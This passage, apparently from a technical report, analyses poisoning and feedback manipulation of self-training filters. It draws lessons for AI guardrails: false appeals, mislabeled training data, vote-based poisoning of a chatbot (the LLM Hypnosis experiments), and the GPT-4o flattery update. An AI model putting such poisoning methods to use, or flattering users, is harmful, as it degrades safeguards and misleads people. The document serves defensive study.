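Another option is to train many small models on different parts of the data and reject any new example that some of them flag as unusual. Kloft and Laskov cite work in which this method removed small amounts of accidental contamination. They also point out that an attacker who knows the small models can write examples that all of them accept.

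Some self-trained detectors are harder to poison. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studied neural networks that monitor industrial control systems and continue to train while in use, and found them robust to poisoning. A successful attack on one type of detector is therefore weak evidence that another type is vulnerable, and guardrails differ from all of these detectors.

### Guardrails with machine-made labels

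Missing labels are a bigger problem for guardrails than for spam filters in one respect. Someone who receives spam usually doesn't want it and has a reason to report it, but the person who gets a harmful answer from a jailbreak is normally the one who asked for it and is unlikely to complain. A user whose harmless question the guardrail refuses may well complain, so user reports can help a developer find false positives but will reveal few false negatives.

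If the developer fills the gap with the guardrail's own verdicts, the result depends on how accurate those verdicts already are, because training strengthens the majority verdict, as in the example of the advertisement. Suppose 1,000 prompts use a new jailbreak. If the guardrail catches 600, most of the labels are correct, and the next version may catch more. If it catches only 400, most of the labels are wrong, and the next version may catch fewer.

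A small amount of human review changes little in the bad case. If people check a random 5% of the prompts, they will correct about 30 of the 600 wrong labels. Reviewing the prompts with scores near 0.5 instead, as OpenAI did, would catch more of the mistakes in that range, but few of those with scores near 0 or 1.

A second language model can also supply the labels. If the developer doesn't retrain this model on the guardrail's output, its mistakes will recur but won't compound. Sangfor labels its training examples this way and favors those that the deployed guardrail gets wrong. Ming and colleagues found that on an unfamiliar threat the guardrail tends to make the same type of mistake, blocking either too much or too little. Training on its disagreements with another model should correct this bias, whereas training on its own verdicts would reinforce it. But if both models make the same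 mistake, they will agree on the wrong label and the training won't correct it.

The DeepQuarantine tests also point to a risk in letting the labeling model read more than the guardrail does. A developer might train a guardrail that reads only the user's prompt, using labels from a model that also reads the answer. An attacker could then send many prompts that resemble those of a competitor's app and continue each conversation until it produces something plainly harmful. The labels would be correct for each conversation as a whole, but the guardrail could learn to block the competitor's prompts. Nobody has reported such an attack in the experiments discussed here. The developer could make the attack harder by giving both models the same text.

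The software that chooses which traffic people review may also be open to attack. Sangfor's search for unfamiliar topics stops flagging a topic once the guardrail has learned it. If an attacker got mislabeled examples of a topic into the training set, the search would be less likely to flag later conversations about it. Malware detection has similar tools for detecting when new samples differ from old ones, and *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines attacks on them.

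The limit on slow drift applies only loosely to a guardrail based on a language model, because such a guardrail does not store a single mean. Still, the calculation suggests that operators should monitor an attacker's share of each topic as well as their share of all traffic. OpenAI found self-harm content in 400 of every million prompts. If an attacker added another 400, they would supply a negligible share of all prompts but half of the examples about self-harm. In the simple detector, an attacker who supplies half of the traffic can move the mean by a full radius.

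None of these experiments measured how quickly wrong labels build up over successive versions of a guardrail. A developer could measure this by having people label a fixed random sample of each round's training data and comparing the error rates. Waiting before assigning labels would also help. DeepQuarantine holds suspicious mail so that Kaspersky can scan it again with newer rules, and a developer could likewise relabel stored prompts with the latest information just before training. A jailbreak that looked harmless on Monday might then enter the training set on Friday with the right label, but the guardrail would have gone four days without training on it.

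## Manipulating user reports

User reports correct mistakes that a filter can't find by itself, but an attacker with an account can file reports too. Feedback manipulation is the use of false reports or votes to change what a filter blocks. People have used it against real services in two ways, voting "not spam" on bad mail so that more of it reaches the inbox, and complaining about legitimate mail and posts so that a provider blocks them.

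### Votes that rescue spam

In June 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen, whom it had already sued for spamming in 2003. *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010) describes the company's allegations that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate by hand. Virus Bulletin (2010) reports that an associate of Mizhen cited such votes as proof that the messages weren't spam, since so many users had moved them out of the junk folder.

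Some marketers also thought of marking their own mail as "not spam." Word to the Wise's *Beware the TINS Army* (2010), whose title abbreviates "this is not spam," describes a client who wanted to open hundreds or thousands of email accounts to do this. The consultancy advised against it because Yahoo, Hotmail and AOL already watched for this pattern, and warned that Yahoo would probably block all of the sender's mail permanently.

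With hijacked accounts, spammers don't need to open new ones. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider. They found that spammers were using bots, programs that run on infected computers, to control large collections of compromised accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The paper calls this vote gaming. The false votes labeled spam as legitimate, so the addresses that sent it could keep sending for longer. Spammers used this form of poisoning in practice, whereas the word attacks on SpamBayes remained experiments.

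Gmail faced similar attacks. Bursztein wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead its classifier. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein gives no vote totals and does not say whether any attempt changed what Gmail delivered.

One reason to attack the "not spam" button is that honest users rarely press it. *Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor, 2009) used a sample of reports from a large email provider, with about 1.5 million "spam" reports a day but only 30,000 "not spam" reports. An attacker who added 30,000 false reports a day could double the "not spam" count or raise the "spam" count by only 2%.

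### Finding accounts that only vote

An account used only to mark mail as "not spam" is hard to spot because it may send no spam itself, and honest people also move mail out of the spam folder.

Older detectors looked for other signs. *BotGraph* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2009) first searched Hotmail's logs for sudden bursts of new accounts from one internet address. It then linked accounts that had logged in from the same addresses and looked for large connected groups. Such groups form because spammers have about 50 times as many accounts as infected computers on an average day, so many accounts must share each computer.

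Over two months, BotGraph found more than 26 million bot-created accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.44%. Its first step alone could find over 20 million, but that step cannot detect hijacked accounts, because their real owners signed up normally.

*EvilCohort* (Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector that uses only a log of which accounts connected from which addresses, so it doesn't depend on signups or spam. It takes one day of the log, drops accounts that used few addresses, links the rest by how many addresses they share, and looks for tightly linked groups. An honest user may connect from home, work and a phone, but a stranger is unlikely to use all the same addresses.

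Judging accounts one at a time works much worse. Stringhini and colleagues examined a day of mail from 21 million webmail accounts. If the provider had flagged every account that used two or more IP addresses, 77% of the flagged accounts would have been ones that sent no spam. With a minimum of ten addresses, the figure was still 32%.

The group method found more than a million malicious accounts on five services in five months. In principle it can also catch accounts that send nothing, but the researchers gave it only records of sent mail on the webmail service. They used login records on the four social networks.

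Ramachandran and colleagues also used clustering, but to find accounts that took part in vote gaming. They detected 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%. They reported that their method was nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods for finding compromised accounts that send spam.

Votes are useful evidence of coordination because an attacker can't vary them freely. The attacker's accounts can connect from different places, but they have to vote for the same campaign to get it out of the spam folder. Two strangers might both mark an airline's newsletter as "not spam", but they are unlikely to do the same for mail from the same thirty obscure servers. Comparing votes should also help detect hired voters, even if each uses a separate computer.

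The right penalty depends on how much a mistake would harm an honest user. At a false positive rate of 0.17%, a provider that checked 100 million honest accounts would wrongly flag 170,000 of them. Ignoring those users' votes would do them little harm, but closing their accounts would cut them off from their mail.

### Complaints against innocent senders

In the second form of feedback manipulation, attackers try to get something harmless blocked or demoted. In 2017 a group from the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores to lower its ranking. Bursztein also reproduces a black-market post about how to use Google's systems against a competitor. Attackers use false reports to harm competitors, take revenge and cover their tracks.

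In email, false complaints threaten newsletters more than private messages. Zheleva and colleagues explain that a system that blocks copies of reported mail can block a private message only if the attacker reports something nearly identical, which is very unlikely. But anyone can subscribe to a newsletter and complain about it. Some honest readers will also complain, so the false reports don't stand out.

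A provider could ignore isolated complaints. In a 2009 discussion among network operators, one participant estimated that waiting for two or more complaints about the same source would prevent about 99% of the false positives he saw. Ramasubramanian (2009), in *Yahoo and their mail filters*, replied that "horizontally scaling" spammers would game such a rule. A spammer who spreads a campaign over enough sources can keep each one below the complaint threshold. Raising the threshold therefore protects honest senders from a few false complaints but lets spammers send more from each source before the provider acts.

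Fake positive votes can also hurt an innocent sender. Bursztein describes attackers who promoted legitimate content with fake activity, either to hide their own content among it or to get Google to punish its owner. If a provider permanently blocks any sender whose mail receives suspicious "not spam" votes, a competitor could cast such votes to get that sender blocked. Bursztein therefore advises operators not to assume that whoever benefits from fake votes arranged them. He also recommends checking whether feedback is authentic and combining it with other signals before penalizing anyone.

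### Limiting what one account can contribute

The simplest defense is to cap how many training examples each user can supply. If one account files 3,000 "not spam" reports and the cap is ten, the operator trains on ten of them and ignores the rest.

Bursztein also suggests decaying weights, so that each further report from the same user counts for less. For example, if the first report counted as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, the 3,000 reports would have a total weight of about 8.6. Unlike a strict cap, this still gives some weight to the later reports of people who honestly report a lot of spam.

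Neither rule stops an attacker who spreads the reports over 3,000 accounts. But both force the attacker to acquire those accounts, which gives clustering methods more data to analyze.

### Weighting reports by trust

Another approach gives more weight to users whose past reports were right. Vipul's Razor, an open-source filter, and its commercial successor from Cloudmark combine reporter trust with message fingerprints, short codes that stay the same when a spammer makes small changes to the text. If a trusted user reports one copy, the system can recognize the others. Zheleva and colleagues note that Cloudmark had published few details of its trust system, so they designed and tested their own.

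Their system gives each user a trust score between 0 and 1 and counts only users above a threshold as trusted. When a trusted user reports a message as spam, the system adds that user's trust to the score of every message with the same fingerprint. Once the total passes a second threshold, the system treats all those messages as spam.

After each period, the system rewards some of the first people who reported a confirmed campaign:

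new trust = old trust + α × (1 − old trust).

If a user votes "not spam" on a campaign that the system has already identified as spam, trust falls:

new trust = old trust − β × old trust.

With a low α and a high β, users gain trust slowly and lose it quickly. A user can gain trust only once per period but can lose it with every false "not spam" vote.

These rules also determine how long an attacker must behave well. With α = 0.1 and a trust threshold of 0.9, a new account needs at least 22 daily rewards to become trusted. Zheleva and colleagues set both values to 0.3 in their test on real reports, so a single reward brought a new account to the threshold. They had no malicious users in that test and wanted the trusted group to grow.

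The second threshold determines how many accounts the attacker needs. The researchers set it at 0.2% of the number of trusted users. With 34,803 trusted users, their largest group, the combined trust of the reports must reach about 70. An attacker would need roughly 230 accounts with a trust of 0.3, or 70 with full trust, to get a newsletter blocked.

If the system always rewards the first reporter, spammers can earn trust by sending a campaign they don't care about and reporting it before anyone else. Zheleva and colleagues suggest rewarding a random selection of early reporters instead, although their test on real data used the simpler rule.

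In those real reports, the 34,803 trusted users made up less than 1% of the provider's accounts. Of the known spam campaigns that had slipped past the existing filter, 43.8% were each reported by at least one trusted user. Trusted users also reported faster, sending 92% of their reports within a day, compared with 83.5% for other users. But coverage dropped significantly when the system required more than one trusted report, as it would have to in practice to resist abuse.

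The researchers then simulated 1,000 users, 15% of them malicious. The malicious users told the truth in 30% of their reports to build trust. The table shows who ended up in the trusted group.

| α (gain) | β (loss) | Malicious share of the trusted group | Share of honest users who were trusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 8% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 14% | 100% |

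With the last settings, the trust system hardly screened anyone, since 15% of all users were malicious. The first settings kept attackers out but also excluded about a fifth of the honest users. Even then, more malicious users became trusted when they told the truth more often, but they made up less than 20% of the trusted group as long as they were a small part of the whole population.

### Hijacked accounts inherit trust

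A spammer who hijacks an account also gains the reputation its owner may have built over years of reporting spam correctly. Suppose 1,000 honest users vote "spam" on a campaign and 3,000 accounts controlled by a spammer vote "not spam." The filter adds up the weight of the votes on each side and chooses the side with the higher total.

| Spammer's accounts | Weight of an honest vote | Weight of a spammer's vote | Share of total weight for "spam" |
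| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any, without trust weights | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| New accounts | 0.8 | 0.05 | 84% |
| Hijacked accounts with good histories | 0.8 | 0.8 | 25% |
| The same hijacked accounts after one penalty | 0.8 | 0.4 | 40% |
| The same hijacked accounts after two penalties | 0.8 | 0.2 | 57% |

Trust weights defeat the new accounts, whose votes have a total weight of 150, compared with 800 for the honest users. The weights make no difference against hijacked accounts whose histories are as good as those of the honest users. In the last two rows, β is set to 0.5, so each penalty halves an account's trust. The spammer wins the first two campaigns and loses the third.

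With a β of 0.9, one penalty would reverse the result, giving "spam" 77% of the weight. But a single mistaken click would also reduce an honest user's trust from 0.8 to 0.08. With α = 0.1, that user would need 15 rewards to get back to 0.8.

A spammer with enough accounts can avoid penalties altogether by using each account only once. Ramachandran and colleagues detected 1.1 million accounts, enough to supply 3,000 new voters for each of 366 campaigns.

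The penalties also depend on someone finding out that the campaign was spam. If the provider treats the winning side of the vote as the truth and the spammer wins, it will penalize the honest voters. With β = 0.5, their weight falls to 0.4, which is only 14% of the total in the next vote. The provider therefore needs evidence from outside the vote, such as staff review or copies of the campaign sent to honeypots, which are addresses set up to attract spam.

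Zheleva and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting only spam reports toward a message's score, so attackers can't protect a spam campaign by casting "not spam" votes from many accounts. But honest users can't protect a newsletter from false complaints that way either, and once the system has identified the newsletter as spam, anyone who reports it as "not spam" loses trust. The researchers also wanted to recognize genuine "not spam" reports, but found this harder because ordinary users file so few.

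The provider could also choose who votes. *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, a patent document, describes a system that asks selected users to judge a sample of their incoming mail, including messages that the existing filter classifies as spam. Suppose a campaign reaches a million accounts, 3,000 of them hijacked, and the provider polls 10,000 of these accounts at random. About 30 of the polled accounts will be hijacked ones. Even if all 30 answer and only one honest user in ten does, honest users cast 97% of the votes. However, polls interrupt people and may expose them to spam that the filter would have hidden.

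### Personal filters on top of a shared one

A provider can also limit how far each person's votes affect everyone else. In *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (2009), Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues gave every user at a large webmail service a personal filter in addition to the shared one. The combined filter adds a shared weight and a personal weight for each word in a message. If most people treat "viagra" as a sign of spam but one user wants such mail, training can give the word a high shared weight and offset it with a negative personal weight for that user.

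Storing a separate weight for every combination of user and word would take too much memory, since 400,000 users and 40 million different words would require 16 trillion weights. The researchers used a hash function, which turns any text into a number, to assign the weights to about four million slots. Unrelated weights sometimes share a slot, but most weights are never used because each user sees only a small part of the vocabulary.

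Attenberg and colleagues trained the filter on ten days of mail and tested it on the next four, using 3.2 million messages. With the false positive rate held at 1%, the combined filter left 30% less spam in inboxes than a shared filter alone. With enough slots, even people who had labeled no mail benefited. They suggest that the personal weights absorbed unusual preferences, and perhaps some malicious votes, that would otherwise have distorted the shared filter.

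To test malicious voting directly, the researchers gave random labels to the mail of up to 40% of the recipients in a public collection of 75,419 messages. The combined filter again did better, provided it had enough slots. They argue that random labels are a harder test than consistently false ones, which a personal filter can learn to reverse.

That argument covers the attacker's own inbox better than anyone else's. Consider a campaign that contains a single new word, and count a "spam" vote as +1 and a "not spam" vote as −1. Suppose training picks the smallest weights that reproduce every vote, as measured by the sum of their squares. If h honest accounts vote "spam" and a attacking accounts vote "not spam," the shared weight is

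(h − a) / (h + a + 1).

In this simplified case, personal filters limit the effect of one very active attacker but not of a coordinated group. With 1,000 honest accounts and one attacker who votes 3,000 times, the shared weight is 0.997, so the attacker has almost no effect. A single filter that averaged all the votes would give the word a weight of −0.5. But if 3,000 attacker accounts vote once each, the shared weight is also −0.5. Personal weights still protect the honest people who voted, but everyone who didn't vote receives the spam.

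### When honest users are wrong

Ordinary users also file false reports, either by clicking the wrong button or by using "spam" to get rid of a newsletter they signed up for. Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, showed that such errors could seriously harm filters that gave near-perfect results when trained on accurate labels. They tried several remedies, including training classifiers on part of the data and discarding examples in the rest whose labels didn't match the classifiers' predictions. The remedies worked against random errors, but real users' mistakes remained difficult to handle.

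Random errors are easier to correct than shared ones because they mostly cancel out. If 100 people vote on a message and each has a 10% chance of clicking the wrong button, about 90 votes will be right. But real mistakes tend to concentrate on the same messages. If 60 of 100 subscribers report a legitimate shop's newsletter because they are tired of it, collecting more votes will make the filter more confident in the wrong label.

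*Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) examines gray mail, messages that one user could reasonably consider spam and another could want. Even the best possible shared filter will perform poorly on gray mail unless it takes users' preferences into account. With a simple model of each user added, the filter caught up to 40% more spam. A trust system can make the problem worse, because a user with unusual tastes will keep disagreeing with the majority and lose influence without having done anything wrong.

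### Thumbs, appeals and refusals

Chatbots collect similar feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and this feedback can change a model's behavior even without an attacker. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it excessively flattering. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check, and noted that users sometimes prefer more agreeable answers.

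The GPT-4o case shows a limit of the defenses against false votes, even though GPT-4o is not a guardrail. Caps, trust scores and clustering all target unusual voters, so they would not have flagged millions of ordinary people who liked being agreed with. An operator can only catch this kind of shift by measuring the model's behavior directly, for example on a trusted test set.

An attacker can use the same buttons deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which a single user could only write prompts and vote on the answers. The user told the model to choose at random between a harmless answer and one containing planted material, then voted for the planted one. After training on these votes, the model became more likely to produce the planted material for people who had not asked for it. The researchers used this method to insert false facts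 and insecure programming habits. They tested it on a model's answers, not on a guardrail.

The closest equivalent to a "not spam" vote is an appeal against a refusal. Suppose a guardrail refuses 10,000 harmless requests and 500 jailbreaks on some topic in a day. If 2% of the honest users appeal and the attackers appeal every time, 200 appeals are honest and 500 are false. About 71% of the appeals are false, although about 95% of the refused requests were harmless. An operator who treated appeals as labels would teach the guardrail to pass jailbreaks. If staff instead reviewed a random 500 refusals, they would see about 24 jailbreaks and could estimate what share of the refusals were mistakes.

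Appeals are also harder than spam reports to check against what other users say. Thousands of people may receive the same spam, and some will report it honestly. Only the person who wrote a jailbreak sees whether the guardrail refuses it, so there may be no honest votes to offset the false ones. Grouping similar prompts would help find coordinated appeals, but all the prompts in a group might come from attackers. Trust scores based on agreement with other users are therefore less useful here than scores based on how often staff upheld a user's earlier appeals, although an attacker who hijacked an account would still get its score.

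False complaints are the opposite problem. A competitor could repeatedly report harmless answers about a company's products as dangerous, hoping the guardrail learns to block the subject. The operator at least has the reported conversation and can check whether the answer was harmful before training on the complaint.

Personal filters are much riskier for a guardrail than for email. A mail user who teaches a personal filter to accept scams gets them in their own inbox, but when a chatbot user teaches a personal guardrail to accept requests for help with weapons, other people bear the risk. An operator could safely let users adjust how strictly a guardrail treats matters of taste, such as swearing, but not how it handles requests that could harm others.

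## Manipulating sender reputation and blocklists

A "spam" or "not spam" vote also changes the sender's reputation, which providers check before they look at the text of the next message. Spammers therefore try to shed a bad reputation or use someone else's good one. An attacker can also try to damage an innocent sender's reputation.

### From spam trap to blocklist

A blocklist is a shared list of addresses or domains. Receivers refuse or distrust mail from those on the list. According to *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010), the engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie began such a list in 1997 with the IP addresses of machines that had sent them spam. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) reports more than 700 known public lists.

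Blocklist operators often use spam traps, or honeypots, which are email addresses that nobody has signed up for mail. An operator lists an IP address after it sends mail to enough traps or draws enough complaints from users or network staff. Some operators check by hand before listing an IP address, which prevents mistakes but takes time.

Mail servers query the blocklist through the domain name system (DNS), which normally turns names into IP addresses. Suppose a machine at 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver a message. The receiving server reverses the four numbers, adds the blocklist's domain name, bad.example.com, and looks up 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com. If the address is listed, DNS by convention returns 127.0.0.2; otherwise it returns an error indicating that the name does not exist. If the address is listed, the server can refuse the connection or count the listing as one sign of spam among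 others.

Listings last from 30 minutes to more than a year. Lewis and Sergeant recommend that listings expire unless the problem continues, and that operators answer removal requests within two days, or seven at most. In their experience, some automated lists make more errors as more time passes since spam was last detected.

A receiver who uses a blocklist also depends on the people who run it. Levine reports that some operators shut down their lists by listing every address on the internet, so any server that still relied on them would have rejected all its mail. Servers can guard against this by looking up two test addresses, since a working list always contains 127.0.0.2 and never contains 127.0.0.1.

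### Reputation as a ratio

Large providers also keep their own records of sender reputation. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how Gmail did this for domains. According to the summary in *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), Gmail used user votes and its own past verdicts to score each domain from 0% (all spam) to 100% (no spam). Metro suggests, as an example, that mail from domains below 5% would count as spam, mail from domains above 80% would count as legitimate, and a statistical filter would judge the rest.

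If every message counts equally, the score is

reputation = good messages / (good messages + spam messages).

An attacker can change either number. The table applies Metro's example thresholds to a small newsletter and a spammer.

| Sender | Good | Spam | Reputation | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newsletter | 950 | 50 | 95% | Delivered |
| Newsletter after 250 more copies go to attackers, who report them | 950 | 300 | 76% | Statistical filter decides |
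| Spammer | 0 | 10,000 | 0% | Blocked |
| Spammer with 1,000 messages that count as good | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9% | Statistical filter decides |
| Spammer with 45,000 messages that count as good | 45,000 | 10,000 | 82% | Delivered |

The spammer needs 527 good messages to escape automatic blocking but more than 40,000 to skip the statistical filter. These could be innocent mail sent to the spammer's own accounts or spam that has received false "not spam" votes. Small senders are the easiest to harm, since the same 250 complaints would lower the score of a newsletter a thousand times larger by only about 0.02 percentage points.

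Spammers have manipulated a similar ratio. Providers watch each sender's complaint rate, the share of delivered messages that recipients report as spam. Word to the Wise describes spammers who added abandoned accounts to their mailing lists because nobody reads those accounts or complains from them. If 300 of 100,000 recipients complain, the rate is 0.3%. Adding 200,000 abandoned accounts lowers it to 0.1%, although the same 300 people complain. Providers responded by checking what kinds of accounts a sender was mailing, a practice that dates back to at least 2006.

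### How much spam came from unlisted addresses

A spammer can also escape a bad reputation by sending from a new IP address. Three studies measured how much spam came from addresses not on the blocklists.

| Where and when | Lists checked | Share of spam from unlisted addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One spam-only domain, 2004 to 2006 | Eight lists | About 20% |
| Two spam traps, March 2007 | Spamhaus and SpamCop | 35% and 10% |
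| Academic network, June 2008 | Spamhaus, SpamCop, SORBS and NJABL | 21% |

The first figure comes from *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, by Ramachandran and Feamster, who collected over 10 million spam messages. The second comes from *Filtering Spam with Behavioral Blacklisting*, by Ramachandran, Feamster and Vempala, who also checked the lists again a month later. The addresses responsible for 59% of the initially unlisted spam at one trap, and 85% at the other, were still unlisted.

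*Shades of Grey* (Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian, 2008) used SpamAssassin to decide which messages were spam. The blocklists SpamCop and Spamhaus each missed a little over a third of the spam, SORBS missed 65% and NJABL missed 98%. SORBS also listed the sources of about 10% of the mail SpamAssassin judged legitimate, including six of Google's mail servers. Some of that 10% may have been spam. SpamAssassin missed about 5% of the spam in hand-sorted mailboxes, and roughly 80% of the network's mail was spam, so missed spam could make up about a fifth of the mail it judged legitimate. But the blocklists mostly disagreed about these messages, which suggests SORBS was wrong about at least some of them.

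These figures are almost two decades old and each describes a few networks, so they are a poor guide to how much the lists miss today. The reasons for the misses are more useful. In the 2008 study, no list caught 67,442 of the outside sources. Only 100 of those sent 20 or more spam messages to the network, and most of the 67,442 appeared there for just a second.

Spammers can evade a blocklist by sending a little spam from each of many addresses, because the operator needs several sightings before listing an address. Suppose an operator lists an address after it hits five spam traps, and one in every 1,000 recipients is a trap. An address that sends 10,000 messages will hit about ten traps, while one that sends 100 will probably hit none. A spammer with 10,000 infected computers can still send a million messages by sending 100 from each.

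Ramachandran, Feamster and Vempala proposed judging email senders by their behavior. Their system, SpamTracker, grouped IP addresses that sent mail to similar sets of domains. If a new address behaved like a group of known spammers, the system treated it as suspicious. In logs from more than 115 domains, it identified many spammers before any blocklist did. The researchers could not confirm from this data how well it distinguished spammers from legitimate senders. Spammers who knew the method could also vary the domains they targeted to try to avoid detection.

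### Spammers who consulted the lists

Blocklists made infected computers more valuable if they were not yet listed. Slides by Dagon, Ramachandran and Feamster quote Steve Linford, the head of Spamhaus, as saying in 2004 that spammers used a network of infected computers until it was blocklisted, and that the owner then sold it to people who wanted to overload websites. Anyone buying or selling such computers therefore had a reason to check the lists.

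Ramachandran, Feamster and Dagon, in *Revealing Botnet Membership Using DNSBL Counter-Intelligence*, searched for these checks in 45 days of queries to a copy of a large blocklist in late 2005. For each machine, they calculated

lookup ratio = addresses it looked up / machines that looked it up.

A real mail server both receives and sends mail, so it looks up other machines' addresses on a blocklist, and other machines look up its address. If it looks up 500 addresses and 400 machines look it up, its ratio of lookups made to lookups received is 1.25. The ratio is much higher for a machine that only checks whether infected computers are still unlisted, because few other machines look it up.

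Computers already known to belong to the Bobax spam network were looking up other addresses, which surprised the researchers, who had expected spammers to run these checks from a few dedicated machines. Five of the busiest computers each looked up between 19,530 and 36,875 addresses. Only 4 to 12 of the addresses on each computer's list had also sent spam to the researchers' trap, so the evidence that the rest were infected is weak, although one trap receives very little of the internet's spam. The researchers saw no infected computer look up its own address, a pattern that would have been easy to spot.

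A blocklist could give false answers to suspected spammers. If it told them that a listed computer was clean, they would waste spam by sending it from that computer. But a false answer to a real mail server could make it accept spam or reject legitimate mail, and spammers could detect false answers by comparing several lists. The researchers suggested this defense but did not test it.

### Borrowed and stolen addresses

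Spammers can also send from IP addresses that belong to someone else. Network operators use BGP, a protocol that relies largely on trust, to announce which ranges of addresses they can reach. A dishonest operator can announce a range that its owner isn't using, send spam from it and then withdraw the announcement.

Vervier, Thonnard and Dacier, in *Mind Your Blocks*, identified 2,655 ranges that they believed attackers had hijacked this way between January 2013 and June 2014. Most of the hijacks lasted less than a day. The researchers received spam from 58 of the ranges hijacked for a week or less, and Spamhaus listed only seven of those before the hijack ended. In two longer hijacks, the listing came after the hijacker had gone, so it could only affect the owner.

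The number of hijacks is less certain than the method. The researchers received spam from only 64 of the 2,655 address ranges and identified the others by their similar routing. An internet provider that had unknowingly carried some of the traffic confirmed 793 cases. However, Leitwert's *Malicious BGP hijacks can be deceiving* (2014) describes a suspected hijack in Bulgaria where the spammers had in fact rented the addresses legitimately.

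Compromised accounts at reputable providers are harder to block, because the same mail servers carry other customers' legitimate mail. Taylor and colleagues found outgoing spam harder to stop than incoming spam. The sender's provider often doesn't learn how the recipient's provider classified a message, so it has less information for judging the account and needs feedback from other providers.

### Getting an innocent sender listed

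Forging someone's address on spam doesn't directly put their mail server on an IP blocklist, because the receiving server sees which machine connected to it. Ramachandran and Feamster note that the connecting machine's IP address is one of the few details a spammer can't forge. An attacker could instead forge a spam trap's address as the sender and write to a nonexistent user at the victim's company. If the company's server accepts the message and later returns it as undeliverable, it sends unsolicited mail to the trap.

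An attacker could also enter a trap address in a competitor's newsletter form. If the newsletter uses confirmed opt-in, it sends one message with a link and adds the address only if someone clicks it. Without confirmed opt-in, the newsletter will keep mailing the trap. Both attacks require knowing a trap address, which is why Lewis and Sergeant let operators keep their traps secret when they publish the reasons for a listing. But secrecy also makes it harder for an innocent sender to find out what went wrong.

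Unlike those two possible attacks, the subscription bombing of August 2016 actually got legitimate senders blocklisted. Spamhaus, which runs the blocklist, describes the attack in *Subscription Bombing* (2016). Over the weekend of August 13 and 14, bots entered more than 100 government email addresses into sign-up forms around the web, at over 1,000 requests a minute. The replies made the mailboxes unusable for a considerable time. About half of them were account confirmations from WordPress sites.

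Spamhaus began listing the IP addresses that sent the most of this mail. It wrote that it did so reluctantly, because it needed to limit the damage. It reasoned that senders who didn't verify addresses were behaving like spammers (KrebsOnSecurity, 2016). CircleID's *Massive cyberattack aimed at flooding .gov email inboxes* (2016) reports that Linford blamed badly run lists that had subscribed every address without consent.

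Confirmed opt-in did not solve the problem, because each false sign-up still produced a confirmation message. One company sent 81,000 of them to nine addresses in two weeks, or about one every two minutes to each address. Complaint rates did not reveal this abuse, because complaints from nine recipients hardly change the rate for a company that mails millions of people. Word to the Wise's *Ongoing subscription form abuse* (2016) says that no one knew what was happening until Spamhaus started listing the senders.

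The listings therefore served a purpose even though the bots had exploited the senders. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the attackers wanted the senders listed. But the episode shows that an outsider can make a legitimate company send mail that meets a blocklist's criteria.

Spamhaus recommended adding a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop bots, to every form that uses confirmed opt-in. The Internet Society reported that only 3% of the top 200 online retailers used a CAPTCHA and 6% used confirmed opt-in. The industry group M3AAWG later promoted a header that marks mail triggered by a web form, which would help receivers recognize a sudden flood of such mail.

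### When antivirus vendors copy each other

When security companies share verdicts, one company's mistake can spread to the others. Antivirus vendors exchange suspicious files through services such as VirusTotal, which lists the verdicts from many vendors' products on each file. In 2010 Kaspersky tested how far vendors relied on one another by uploading 20 harmless files and flagging ten of them as malicious. Within ten days, as many as 14 other vendors were also flagging those ten.

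Attackers later exploited the same weakness. Reuters reported in August 2015 that Microsoft had found thousands of harmless files altered to look malicious. Microsoft began investigating in 2013, after its antivirus product quarantined legitimate printer software. Someone had inserted malicious code into a copy of the software, and the antivirus product had learned to detect features that the copy shared with the original. Former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that their company had run such a campaign against its rivals, but Kaspersky denied it.

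In Kaspersky's test, 14 of the 15 vendors that gave the same verdict may have had no evidence except the first vendor's verdict. A receiver that trusts a file's rating because many vendors share it would count one mistake 15 times. Shared verdicts should therefore record who examined the file and who only copied the result.

### What sender authentication fixed

Email originally let anyone write any address in the "From" line. Three standards now make this harder:

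- **SPF** lets a domain publish which machines may send its mail.
- **DKIM** adds a digital signature that the receiver can check against a key published by the signing domain.
- **DMARC** compares the domain in the "From" line with the domains that SPF and DKIM have verified. As Word to the Wise explains, a match with either one is enough.

Authentication lets a filter tie reputation to a sender's domain, which is more stable than an IP address. Gmail was already doing this in 2006, when, according to Metro, it could not authenticate 26% of legitimate messages and about 40% of spam passed authentication. Google said in October 2023 that Gmail users were receiving 75% fewer unauthenticated messages after it began requiring some form of authentication. Since February 2024, it has required SPF, DKIM and DMARC from anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts.

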